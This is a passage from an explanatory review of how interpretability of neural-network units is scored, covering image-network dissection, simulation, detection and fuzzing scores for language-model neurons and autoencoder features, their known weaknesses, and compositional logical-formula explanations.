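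Bau and colleagues later replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation model, a program that outlines objects automatically. Oikarinen and Weng point out that training this model still requires densely labelled images, and that the concepts are limited to those it was trained on.

New work still uses the same collections. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) compares the inputs that activate a neuron with those that don't, and uses a hierarchy of concepts to find a description that separates them. The method was first applied to ADE20K, one of the sources of Broden, and the 2026 paper repeats the analysis on SUN2012, another large image benchmark. The comparison doesn't obviously require convolution, but labelled photographs were available for it.

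### Inputs that people can read

When there are no labels, a score can rely on people or on a model that imitates them, but only if people can read the inputs. Zhang and colleagues say an explanation should use understandable terms drawn from knowledge of the task, and their survey lists examples for three fields.

| Field | Raw input | Understandable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Pixels | Image patches; visual concepts such as colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes |
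| Language processing | Word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) | Words |
| Bioinformatics | Sequences | Motifs |

The list has no row for tables or sensor recordings, but Zhang and colleagues present it only as a set of examples, so such terms may still exist. The two omissions probably have different explanations. The columns of a table often have understandable names already, though a hidden unit that combines twelve of them may not correspond to anything with a name. A vibration recording from a machine has no named parts, and most people, including participants recruited online, would see only a wavy line where an engineer might see a worn bearing.

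Everyday photographs make human testing fast and cheap. Zimmermann and colleagues accepted participants who finished about fifty trials in as little as 135 seconds, less than three seconds per trial. They paid $15 an hour, and the whole study cost about $12,000. If the trials had required specialists who worked equally fast but charged $150 an hour, the study would have cost about $120,000.

This advantage applies only to familiar images. Judging units in a mammogram network takes medical knowledge, so the 2018 mammogram paper relies on experts. It also focuses on the final convolutional layers, whose units are more likely to match the terms radiologists use.

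However, the need for expertise doesn't stop researchers from testing explanations with people. Intended users in healthcare often have specialist knowledge, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that tables were the most common type of data, used in 35 papers, compared with 27 for images and 12 for time series. These papers evaluate explanations for users, not scores for hidden units, so they don't show that people can recognize what a unit in a tabular network does. But they make it unlikely that researchers neglected tables when building unit scores simply because people can't evaluate explanations of tabular data.

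### Shared networks and visual neuroscience

Researchers could also download the same image classifiers and test them on the same photographs. This made it possible to compare 835 networks with the Machine Interpretability Score. Networks trained on tables of data are harder to compare, because a network trained on loan applications can't process hospital records. A researcher could compare several networks trained on one table, but a new table would require new networks and new concepts.

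Tools also became specialized for particular convolutional networks, which gives researchers a reason to keep studying those networks. Much of the work on synthetic images used GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings chosen for it didn't work well elsewhere. The best settings sometimes differed even between two units in the same layer, so they wrote a program to search for suitable settings for every unit, which took two to 90 minutes per batch of images. They gave up on synthetic images for vision transformers because the existing method didn't produce coherent pictures and the proposed adaptation included a step they couldn't justify.

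Unit scores rest on an idea older than convolutional networks, that a single unit can be studied by finding what it responds to. In the 1950s and 1960s, Hubel and Wiesel recorded single cells in the visual cortex of cats and classified them by the patterns they responded to. Klindt and colleagues trace the idea further back, to the doctrine that individual neurons carry individual meanings. In the model of vision that grew out of Hubel and Wiesel's work, early cells detect simple features such as lines, and later cells combine them into shapes and whole objects. That model helped inspire convolutional networks, so it was natural to study their channels the way neuroscientists had studied cells. Bau and colleagues note that their procedure resembles the one used for biological neurons.

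This is the hardest of the four causes to test, because the evidence consists of researchers' accounts of their own field. Zimmermann and colleagues say only that neuroscience "possibly" inspired the study of single units. The precedent explains why researchers asked the question about image networks first, but they can ask it about other networks too. Neuroscientists have partly moved on to studying how groups of neurons represent things together, much as later interpretability studies have moved from neurons to directions.

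### Whether local activity makes a unit easier to understand

Convolution may make units easier to understand as well as easier to score. A person can recognize what a channel responds to if it is active only on a dog's ear, but a unit that combines information from the whole image may not match anything recognizable. If local activity only makes units easier to score, a better score could remove the difference between convolutional and fully connected units, but if it also makes them understandable, fully connected units would be harder to understand under any score.

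Colin and colleagues measured the locality of features in their six vision transformers with a formula applied to the RISE heatmaps:

H = (√n − S / R) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels, S is the sum of the heatmap's non-negative values and R is the square root of the sum of their squares. A heatmap with the same value everywhere has H = 0, and one with a single active pixel has H = 1. For a heatmap with four pixels, two equally active and two at zero, H is 2 − 1.41 = 0.59.

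They averaged H over each feature's nine most activating images and then over each network's features. Their second measure was the compressed size of the heatmap file relative to its original size. Heatmaps compress better when their active pixels form a few compact groups, so negative correlations in the last column mean that more compact activity goes with higher interpretability.

| Interpretability measure | Correlation with H | Correlation with compressed size |
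|---|---|---|
| Localizability (clicking) | 0.91 | −0.64 |
| Plausibility of descriptions | 0.99 | −0.52 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.82 | −0.88 |

All three correlations with H are statistically significant, but only the last of those with compressed size is. H doesn't measure whether the active pixels are close together. In the four-pixel example, H is 0.59 whether the two active pixels touch or lie in opposite corners. So the evidence is stronger for activity that covers few pixels than for activity in one place. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that compressed size also has a weakness, because a completely uniform heatmap compresses well too.

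Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship among individual units in convolutional networks. They expected units to be easier to understand if their activation maps had high local contrast, meaning that the activity stood out at particular locations. The correlations between local contrast and the human scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across networks. With about 84 units per network, a correlation must be larger than about 0.21 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The strongest correlation, −0.24, passed that threshold but had the opposite sign to what they expected.

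These results can both be correct because they concern different comparisons. Colin and colleagues compared the averages of six networks that also differ in other ways. The two supervised networks, for instance, could have features that are more local and more understandable for separate reasons. Colin and colleagues' best example is DINOv3, which was explicitly trained to promote local features and did much better than DINOv2 on the clicking task, but locality isn't the only difference between those two networks.

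The experiments also gave participants different information. Colin and colleagues showed a heatmap next to every example image, so participants could easily see where to look when a feature's active area was small. Zimmermann and colleagues showed plain photographs. Locality may therefore have made the explanation easier to read without making the feature simpler. The small image crops used to score plausibility suit local features and could have contributed too, but they are probably not the main reason, since the networks' ranking hardly changed when Colin and colleagues used whole images.

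On balance, the evidence suggests that local activity helps people point to a feature and describe it when they can see where it is active. It doesn't show that local units are easier to understand in general. Researchers could investigate this with two inexpensive tests. They could calculate the correlation within each of the six networks, across its roughly 500 to 1,300 features, to keep training data and objectives constant. They could also repeat the tasks without heatmaps to check whether local features keep their advantage.

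### Which causes depend on the architecture

Comparing different combinations of network and data helps to separate the causes.

| Network and data | Units have an activation for each position | Labels for those positions | People can read the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, everyday photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convolutional, brain scans | Yes | For tumour regions | With expertise |
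| Convolutional, mammograms | Yes | Generally not | With expertise |
| Convolutional, sensor recordings | Yes, for points in time | Varies | With expertise |
| Fully connected, everyday photographs | No | Yes, but no activations to compare them with | Yes |
| Fully connected, customer records | No | Not applicable | One column at a time |

A convolutional network for mammograms has activation maps but not the other two advantages. A fully connected network for photographs lacks only the maps, which a researcher can partly replace by counting whole images or hiding parts of the input. So the data probably explains more of the concentration than the architecture does, although the two are hard to separate historically because convolutional networks were the standard choice for images.

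Making synthetic images also requires an input that people can look at, but the unit can be in any kind of layer. Zhang and colleagues credit Erhan and colleagues with introducing the technique, which they used on deep belief networks, an early type of network usually built from fully connected layers.

Even the architectural cause applies beyond convolutional networks. Network Dissection needs an activation for each position, which a vision transformer also provides. Colin and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on 196 or 256 patches per image. Scores that use one number per image don't need positions, so the survey of 835 networks could include fully connected layers, which scored slightly higher than convolutional ones. For the same reason, Klindt and colleagues could apply their index to brain recordings.

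Newer work has used this freedom. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) uses CLIP-Dissect to label neurons throughout vision transformers. It adds a threshold for how well a label must match, because some neurons may have no clear label. Since 2023, researchers have also scored neurons in language models by predicting their activations from written descriptions. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) studies transformer neurons on inputs labelled with concepts, and finds that different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron.

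Scores for single neurons and predefined concepts have received less attention in this newer work. *ConceptTracer* (2026) proposes two such scores based on information theory and describes the approach as underexplored compared with established explanation tools and methods that train an additional model, such as a sparse autoencoder. The range of layer types studied has also grown less than the range of networks suggests, because the fully connected units in a standard transformer still have an activation for every patch or token, unlike AlexNet's 8,192 fully connected hidden units, which receive the whole image at once.

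## Scoring language-model units by predicting their activations

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced a score that measures how well a written explanation of a language-model unit predicts the unit's activations. One language model writes the explanation, and another uses it to predict the activations. This is Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation with a model in place of the person, so it needs neither labelled concepts nor human participants.

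For images, a highlighted region often suggests what a unit responds to. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that highlighting works less well for text. A highlighted dog's ear in a photograph has only a few plausible interpretations, such as the ear itself, its shape or its texture. But if the highlighted token is "Socrates" in "Socrates is human", the unit might be responding to the name, the person, the subject of a premise or the capital letter. A written explanation can specify which one.

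### The simulation score

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how Bills and colleagues scored neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The much larger GPT-4 wrote the explanations and made the predictions:

1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and select the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. GPT-4 receives these passages with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation, such as "words that express negation".
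3. GPT-4 then receives the explanation and a set of passages without activations, and predicts the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If aₜ is the real activation on token t, sₜ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all tokens in the set, the score is

r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (sₜ − s̄)²)

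Suppose the only passage is "He never paid, not once" (ignoring the comma), and two explanations lead to these predictions:

| | He | never | paid | not | once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Predicted from "negation" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicted from "payment" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

For "negation", both averages are 3, the top of the fraction is 57, and the two sums below it are 56 and 72. The score is 57 / √(56 × 72) = 0.90. The same calculation gives −0.30 for "payment". Doubling every prediction would leave both scores unchanged, so the simulator doesn't have to get the scale right.

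Most neurons are active so rarely that a few random passages might contain no activations to predict. The published scores therefore use five passages that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones.

GPT-2 XL is a transformer. It alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and blocks of fully connected layers, which process each token separately. The 307,200 neurons that Bills and colleagues scored are the hidden units of these fully connected blocks, so the method doesn't require convolution. However, like the fully connected units of a vision transformer, these neurons have an activation for each position in the input, so the simulator can predict their activations token by token.

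Most neurons scored badly. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, which is well under 1% of the total. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, and scores were lower in later layers and for larger networks. People preferred explanations with higher scores, so the score relates to human judgement. OpenAI notes that a neuron may score low because it is polysemantic, because it represents something people have no word for, or because GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people.

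Bills and colleagues also searched for other directions in layer 10. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and predict its activations, adjusted the direction to match the predictions better, and repeated these steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. This fits the evidence from image networks that neurons are not the best basis. However, the comparison favours the new directions because the search adjusted them to raise the same score.

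A more demanding version of the score uses ablation. The researchers overwrite the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measure how much the network's predictions of the next token change. They then do the same with the neuron's average activation. If D is the average change in each case, the ablation score is

1 − D(predicted activations) / D(average activation)

If replacing a unit's real activations with the predicted ones changes the model's output by 0.02, and replacing them with their average changes it by 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation between predicted and real activations instead, because ablation takes much more computation and they found the correlation a reasonable substitute.

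### Detection and fuzzing

Sparse autoencoders can have millions of features, so calculating even the simulation score for all of them takes a lot of compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed simpler tests based only on whether a feature is active. They argue that this loses little information, because a feature is inactive on almost all text and most of the variation in its activations is between zero and nonzero values.

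In detection, a language model receives an explanation and several passages and predicts which passages contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, the passages have some tokens marked, and the model classifies each passage by whether those tokens fit the explanation. The marks are on active tokens in the activating passages and on inactive tokens in the others.

A common way to score the answers is balanced accuracy:

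BA = ½ × (share of activating passages answered "yes" + share of non-activating passages answered "no")

If the model correctly labels 70 of 100 activating passages and 90 of 100 non-activating ones, its balanced accuracy is (0.70 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.80. Labeling every passage as activating gives 0.50, even when most of the passages are activating.

Detection and fuzzing reveal different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't", and the explanation is "the word stop". EleutherAI, the research group that developed the method, points out that simulation can give this kind of broad explanation a high score. Fuzzing can miss the mistake too, because the explanation identifies the right token. Detection can expose it, but only if some of the non-activating passages contain "stop" without "don't". Random passages rarely do, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the way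 non-activating passages are selected needs more work.

Using Llama 3.1 70B to score 100,000 features on 100 passages each would cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The correlation was only 0.32 for a method that compares numerical representations of the explanation and the passages, and 0.34 for one that measures whether the explanation makes the activating passages easier for a language model to predict.

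For their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues chose ten activating passages from each tenth of a feature's range of activations. They found that explanations written from only the strongest activations described those well but often missed the weaker ones. A score based only on the strongest activations would hide this failure. In their tests, features from sparse autoencoders scored significantly higher than neurons. Counting only the most active neurons on each token raised the neurons' scores, but they were still lower than the features' scores.

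Researchers use scores like these to compare sparse autoencoders as well as individual features. SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark, includes eight metrics that cover reconstruction, concept detection, interpretability and the separation of different features. Its interpretability metric is a detection score, so an autoencoder does well if its features are easy to explain in words.

### Accurate predictions and actual function

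In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the explanations of 300 neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence. They also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether each token fit the explanation.

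Precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50, so about a third of the words that fitted an explanation didn't activate the neuron, and half of the text that activated it didn't fit the explanation. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The average F1-score was 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons.

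The explanations therefore contained real information, but much less than scores above 0.8 suggest. The test is strict, because it counts any activation above zero, while GPT-4 wrote the explanations from the strongest activations. Even so, the simulation score can fail to penalize an explanation that is too broad. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". Half of this explanation is wrong, but the score falls only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

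Some of the errors come from vague wording. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". That explanation could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza or both, so its score depends partly on how the simulator interprets it.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that the network uses for a given concept. In one example, GPT-2 XL receives "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers give a neuron the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the network should now answer 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. In each test they swapped the activations of a growing share of the neurons, starting with those whose explanations linked them most confidently to the concept.

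On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked no better than choosing them at random. Explanations about numbers did better than random, but far worse than simply choosing the neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant tokens. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. The network's fully connected layers therefore carried the information, and activations could be used to narrow down where, but the explanations were little help. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect.

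Bills and colleagues claimed only to explain which text activates a neuron, so this result doesn't contradict them. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences, and the same explanation would fit both. Still, the result does mean that a high simulation score is not a good reason to edit a particular neuron.

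Some features with low scores may have a clear function that these tests don't measure. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the network produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. Its detection score was only 0.6. Across features, they found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and a score for how well an explanation describes a feature's effect on the output.

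### High scores in random transformers

A feature can also have a good explanation when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

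- The original model before any training.
- A model with random weights that have the same average and variance as the trained ones.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input.
- A control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token gets new random numbers instead of its usual embedding.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B write the explanations and do the fuzzing test. Their score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random correctly marked example above a random incorrectly marked one, so guessing at random would score 0.5 on average.

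In the largest model, the scores of the trained network and the networks with random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random networks were also closer to the trained network than to the control on several measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations. The random networks did less well in small models such as Pythia-70m, and Bricken and colleagues (2023) had also found that these scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. The scores therefore seem to get worse at separating trained from random networks as the networks get larger.

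Features in the random control network may score highly because each word still has the same embedding every time it occurs. The network therefore responds to a word like "bank" fairly consistently, and the autoencoder can find a feature for it. "The word bank" correctly explains that feature, so the high score is accurate, but the feature reflects the input rather than anything the network learned. The Machine Interpretability Score has the same weakness.

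Heap and colleagues looked for a difference that the fuzzing score had missed. For each feature, they took the passages that activated it most and calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the total activation. A feature active only on "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread equally over four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random networks it stayed low, because most features responded to one or a few tokens.

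Entropy can't replace the fuzzing score because it was also high in the control, where features responded to many tokens for no describable reason. But a feature with both a good explanation and high entropy is harder to dismiss as a copy of the input. Heap and colleagues recommend reporting measures like entropy and routinely running the same tests on random networks.

### Correct answers without the explanation

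*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), a preprint from the company Dimension Gate, shows that a simple rule can pass some fuzzing tests without using the explanation. Chen examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website with explanations and scores for features of sparse autoencoders. The main sample has 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 stored tests.

A typical test has 20 activating and five non-activating passages. The software cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of these passages it falls on the ninth token. The software also marks the same positions in every non-activating passage in a test, and these almost never include the ninth. Chen's position rule therefore classifies a passage as activating whenever the ninth token is marked. It reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for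 the language models that received the explanations.

Counting the marks works nearly as well, because the non-activating passages average 3.6 marks and the activating ones 1.9. Chen found similar clues in other data, including test items built with delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues' group released. In those items, one token is marked in every non-activating passage but in only 4.3% of the activating ones.

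| Test items | Position rule | Count rule | Language models with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 500 features | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 features | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Built with delphi, 50 features | 0.978 | 0.944 | Not tested |

SAEBench also centres most of its passages on the strongest activation. But neither rule can be used on a detection test, because it has no marked tokens.

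A related problem is that predictions can get a positive simulation score by identifying the active passage without identifying the active word. Suppose one passage has the activations 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and another has five zeros. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second has a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons from Bills and colleagues' study, GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160 on average. Predicting each passage's true average activation for all of its tokens would score 0.288.

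That calculation requires the real activations, but the order of the passages in the published files also gives information about them, because each neuron's five most activating passages come first. A rule that predicts activity on the first five passages scores 0.227, again higher than GPT-4. A score of 0.2 on these data therefore can't be taken as evidence of a good explanation. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 used the passage order, since it did not have this information when it made its predictions.

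Neuronpedia stored the passages, the activations and the answers but not the marks, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the software's code and infer which version the site had used. If the marks in the non-activating passages were at random positions, the position rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. The count rule's score of 0.969 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on these positions.

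It is also unclear whether the language models used the clues. In a smaller sample, the position rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 items per model, and the models got nearly all of these right. But they tended to be more accurate on features for which the count rule worked well. The number of marks may have influenced them, or these features may be easier to recognize.

The paper also doesn't show that the clues change which features score highest. Chen tested 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that rates predefined options instead of generating text. Jev's average simulation score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred passages and 0.331 on passages without the position clue, though differences in the length and mix of the passages may explain some of the drop. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, and a test that Chen had specified in advance didn't show that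 the position clue reordered the features. With one scorer and 49 features, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Chen cites a 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues, who found that settings such as the source of the text and the random choice of examples changed scores more than the type of autoencoder did. These settings also changed which features scored highest. Comparing scores from different pipelines is therefore risky, even when the scores have the same name and scale.

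### Better tests

The simplest control is to shuffle the explanations, so that each feature is scored with another feature's explanation. If the score barely changes, the original explanation contributed little. Chen also proposes cutting passages at random offsets, so that the strongest activation can fall anywhere in the passage. When passages were centred on the strongest activation, predicting activity on the middle token alone gave an average simulation score of 0.732. With random offsets, predicting activity at the same position for every feature scored only 0.015, even when the best position was chosen after the fact.

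On the same random-offset passages, Jev scored 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the correct explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. These differences are good evidence that both models used the explanations, though the scores are much lower than on the original passages.

For fuzzing, the marks in non-activating passages would have to match those in activating passages in number and position. If they matched exactly, any rule based only on the marks would have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.50. Chen derived this result but didn't build or test such items.

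Random offsets don't prevent a model from scoring well by identifying only the active passages. Chen therefore separates the simulation score into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The first part measures how well the predictions distinguish tokens within a passage, and the second how well they distinguish one passage from another. r_w is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' real and predicted averages. η is the score that the true passage averages would get as predictions (0.288 in the GPT-2 XL sample), and η̂ is the corresponding quantity for the predictions. About 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331 came from distinguishing tokens within passages.

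Chen more broadly recommends reporting, alongside the main score, the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation. A balanced accuracy of 0.84 means something different if such a rule reaches 0.98 than if it reaches 0.50. But the features of a random transformer would probably pass these controls too, since the explanation "the word bank" predicts its own feature much better than a shuffled explanation would. A comparison with a random network shows whether the feature depends on training, and only an intervention can show whether the network uses it.

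Researchers have also tried to determine whether a low score comes from a problem with the feature or with the explanation. FADE, a 2025 framework by Puri and colleagues, distinguishes between ways a description can fail. Paulo and Belrose (2026) avoid the problem by evaluating features without generating explanations, as the two-choice task does for image networks.

### Combining the scores of many features

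Even a reliable score for each feature leaves open how to score a whole autoencoder. The usual method is to average over features, which gives every feature equal weight. Zhang and Wang argue that this hides problems in the features that contribute most. They define a feature's dominance on an input x as

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i and the sum includes all features. If three features have activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose their interpretability scores are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The plain average is 0.77, but weighting by dominance gives 0.66, because most of the activation comes from the feature that is hardest to understand.

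Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of autoencoders with between 4,000 and 128,000 features. The ten features that were active most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and for more than 30% in some autoencoders. The most dominant features were also systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. An autoencoder can therefore have a high average interpretability score even though the features that contribute most to its reconstructions are hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang propose Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) to detect this.

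DAME is part of a broader framework in which the features should together form a set of "atomic interpretable units". Ideally, each feature would stand for one concept and each concept would have one feature. This leads to five requirements:

- Each feature represents a single concept.
- No two features represent the same concept.
- The features cover all the concepts that the layer represents.
- Every feature is active on some inputs.
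- Only a few features are active on any one input.

Simulation, detection and fuzzing mainly test the first requirement. An autoencoder with fifty features for the word "bank" could score very well on all three but would fail the second requirement.

The third requirement is the hardest to test, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model's layer. Zhang and Wang use the autoencoder's reconstruction accuracy as a proxy. But Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders can also reconstruct the activations of random networks well, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the features cover concepts the network has learned.

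Dominance is also limited because it measures only a feature's share of the activation, while the feature's effect on the output also depends on what later layers do with it. A feature with a small activation could change the network's answer even when a dominant feature hardly affects it. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their requirements are necessary but not sufficient for explaining causes.

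## Matching units to concepts in text, sound, graphs and board positions

Simulation, detection and fuzzing replace a list of concepts with a written explanation. Other researchers still use a list, but for networks that don't process photographs. They only need to know which inputs have a concept and how strongly each input activates a unit.

| Data | What receives a score | One activation for each | Concepts | Matching rule |
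|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Neuron in a fully connected layer | Pair | Words, parts of speech and word overlap | IoU over pairs |
| Sound clips | Neuron in an audio transformer | Clip | 50 kinds of sound | Similarity between activations and ratings of captions |
| Graphs | Neuron in a graph network | Node | Properties of nodes, such as the type of atom | IoU, weighted by activation |
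| Chess positions | Whole layer of a convolutional network | Square and channel | Values that a program calculates | Accuracy of a linear prediction |

### Logical formulas as labels

The method for sentence pairs began as an extension of Network Dissection, which gives each unit a single label even if the unit responds to several things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allows the label to be a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A pixel belongs to the concept if its labels make the formula true, and the score is still the IoU between the concept's pixels and the unit's mask.

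There are too many formulas to try them all. With the 1,105 concepts in their image experiment, there are already about 1.2 million ways to join two concepts with AND or OR. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every concept, using AND, OR and NOT, and keep the ten best results.
3. Repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length.

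This search can miss the best formula if its parts score badly on their own. Later work, such as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), addresses this problem.

In the image experiment, Mu and Andreas scored the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was inevitable, because a search that allows longer formulas can still choose a short one. But the formulas corrected some misleading labels. Network Dissection labelled one channel "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The channel's best ten-concept formula included many kinds of sports field, excluded football fields and had an IoU of 0.17.

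Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 channels by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. In 28 of the meaningful channels, the formula looked like a random list. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a channel that detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. A formula can therefore compensate for a missing concept, but a person still has to look at the images to tell these channels from polysemantic ones.

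Longer formulas also make Bau and colleagues' count of unique detectors useless. With single labels, only 42% of the labels belonged to just one channel, and 15 channels shared the label "pool table". When the formulas had length ten, every channel had its own label, so the count would equal the number of channels.

### Fully connected units in a sentence classifier

The image version of compositional explanations needs pixel labels and is mainly suitable for convolutional neurons. *CoSy* describes the method as a whole this way, but Mu and Andreas's second experiment used neither pixel labels nor convolutional neurons.

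The network in that experiment receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Two fully connected layers of 1,024 neurons then process the combined lists. Mu and Andreas scored the neurons in the second layer, each of which has only one activation for the whole input, unlike the fully connected units in a transformer.

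The probe set was 10,000 sentence pairs. The concepts were the presence of each of the 2,000 most common words and each part of speech, checked separately in the premise and the hypothesis, and four levels of word overlap between the two sentences. A program can check all of these, so nobody had to label anything by hand. Mu and Andreas also added an operator that matches a word or any of its five nearest neighbours in meaning. They counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, and left out neurons active on fewer than 500 pairs.

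Many neurons followed simple rules. One was active when "nobody" appeared in the hypothesis and a few other words and parts of speech were missing from the premise (IoU 0.465). Another responded to words such as "sitting", "eating" and "sleeping" in the hypothesis (0.239), and a third mainly to pairs with at least 75% word overlap (0.118). The average IoU kept rising even as formulas grew beyond length 30. Formulas that long can fit the probe set by chance, so they need testing on separate inputs.

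These IoU values aren't comparable with those for images, or even with one another. If a neuron is active on 59% of the pairs, a formula that is true of every pair has an IoU of 0.59, although it explains nothing. One of Mu and Andreas's formulas must be true of most pairs, because it requires only a noun in the premise and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis. Its IoU is 0.586, higher than the "nobody" neuron's, yet Mu and Andreas describe the function of the neuron it matches as unclear. The problem hardly affects the image experiment, where every channel is active on 0.5% of positions and a formula that is always true would score 0.005. When units differ in how often they are active, researchers should compare each IoU with the score of a formula that is always true.

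Mu and Andreas also asked whether interpretable neurons help the network. For each neuron, they measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate it. This accuracy tended to increase with the neuron's IoU in the image network (a correlation of 0.31) and decrease with it in the sentence network (−0.60).

They attribute the result to the list of concepts. Broden's objects help in recognizing scenes. For example, a channel that detects beds is useful for identifying bedrooms. But single words are rarely enough to decide whether one sentence implies another, so a neuron that closely follows a simple rule about words is probably using a shortcut, such as treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. This explanation is plausible, although differences in how often the neurons are active may also have influenced the correlation. Either way, a high score for matching concepts doesn't mean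 that a network is reasoning well.

The formulas also predicted some of the networks' mistakes. Given the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", the sentence network correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as following from it. Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the premise neither implies nor contradicts, and the network classified it as a contradiction. In the image experiment, one channel that contributes to the class "swimming hole" detects water that isn't blue. Colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto", and the same edit worked on several other networks. These are selected examples, but they connect the formulas to the networks' behaviour, which an IoU alone can't do.

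### Sound

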